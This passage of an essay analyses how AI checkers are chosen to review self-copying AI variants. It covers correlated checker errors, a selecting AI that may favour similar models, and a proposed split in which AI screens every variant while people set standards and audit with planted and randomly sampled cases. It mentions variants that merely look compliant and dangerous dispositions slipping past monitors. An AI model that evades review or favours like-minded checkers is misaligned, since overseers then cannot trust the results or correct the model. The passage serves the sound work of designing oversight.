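Selection also makes a pair of checkers less effective over time, just as a hidden test becomes less effective when a developer keeps reusing it. The inherited defects that survive are the ones both checkers miss, so the correlation between the checkers' errors moves towards 1 for the dangerous variants that remain.

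### Who chooses the checker

The obvious ways of selecting an AI checker can favour a useless one. Suppose the developer picks the checker that agrees most often with the human reviewer's past decisions. A checker that approves everything would agree with 485 of 500 decisions, or 97 percent. A perfect checker, which rejects exactly the 5 dangerous variants, would agree with only 96.4 percent if the human had caught one of the five, and would score higher than the checker that approves everything only if the human had caught at least three (author's calculations). Agreement with the selecting AI is an even worse criterion, because a checker that approves everything agrees with all 500 of its recommendations.

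If the selecting AI also chooses its checker, any preference it has for similar models applies to that choice too. Adding a third AI to check the second raises the same problem. Research already uses checkers that are similar to the AIs they check. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the monitors ran on the same model as the agents they monitored.

The chain of AIs checking AIs can end without a perfect judge if some answers come from outside the process. A developer can test each checker on planted variants whose dispositions people have independently confirmed. The developer can also keep an old checker that later rounds of selection have not affected, although it may be too weak to understand what newer variants do.

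AI can't remove most of this human work. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its bias can cut the number of verified answers needed by more than half. Testing whether two checkers fail independently is especially slow, because joint failures are rare. An 80 percent chance of telling a correlation of 0.39 from zero would require about 110 planted variants, which would take 440 hours to confirm at four hours each (author's calculation).

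### A division both sides could accept

Defenders of AI review want an AI to do the exhaustive reading, which is the part people do worst. Critics don't want any AI system to make the final decision about what counts as a good AI system. Both demands can be met if the AI reviewer screens every variant for defects that leave evidence, while people control the standard it applies and the cases used to test it.

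At the hypothetical developer, the AI reviewer would read the logs of all 500 variants and reject or question some of them. The human reviewer would no longer sign 500 recommendations. Of the 100 hours a month, they could spend 40 confirming ten planted variants, 40 examining ten randomly chosen variants that the AI reviewer had passed, and 20 on disputed cases.

The random examinations would rarely find an occasional miss. If the AI reviewer catches 89 percent of dangerous variants, the chance that a person finds one it missed is only about 12 percent over a year. But if the reviewer always misses a new defect that 1 percent of variants have, the chance is 70 percent (author's calculations, assuming that a full examination always finds the defect). The random sample therefore helps detect defects that the reviewer misses every time, while the planted variants measure its ordinary catch rate.

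People would still decide what the scoring rule rewards, which dispositions disqualify a variant, which checker to use and when to replace it. They would also decide whether to stop copying when the evidence can't settle a question, as with variant C. These decisions come up far less often than 500 times a month, which is a reply to defenders who might object that this gives slow human judgement a veto over a fast process.

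The hardest point to agree on is who may overrule the AI reviewer's rejections. If a person can, they will be under pressure to restore doubtful variants when a release deadline is near. If nobody can, false rejections give an advantage to variants that merely look compliant. A compromise would be to let a person restore a variant only after a full examination, and to examine a few randomly chosen rejected variants each month. These monthly examinations would also show how often the AI reviewer rejects good variants.
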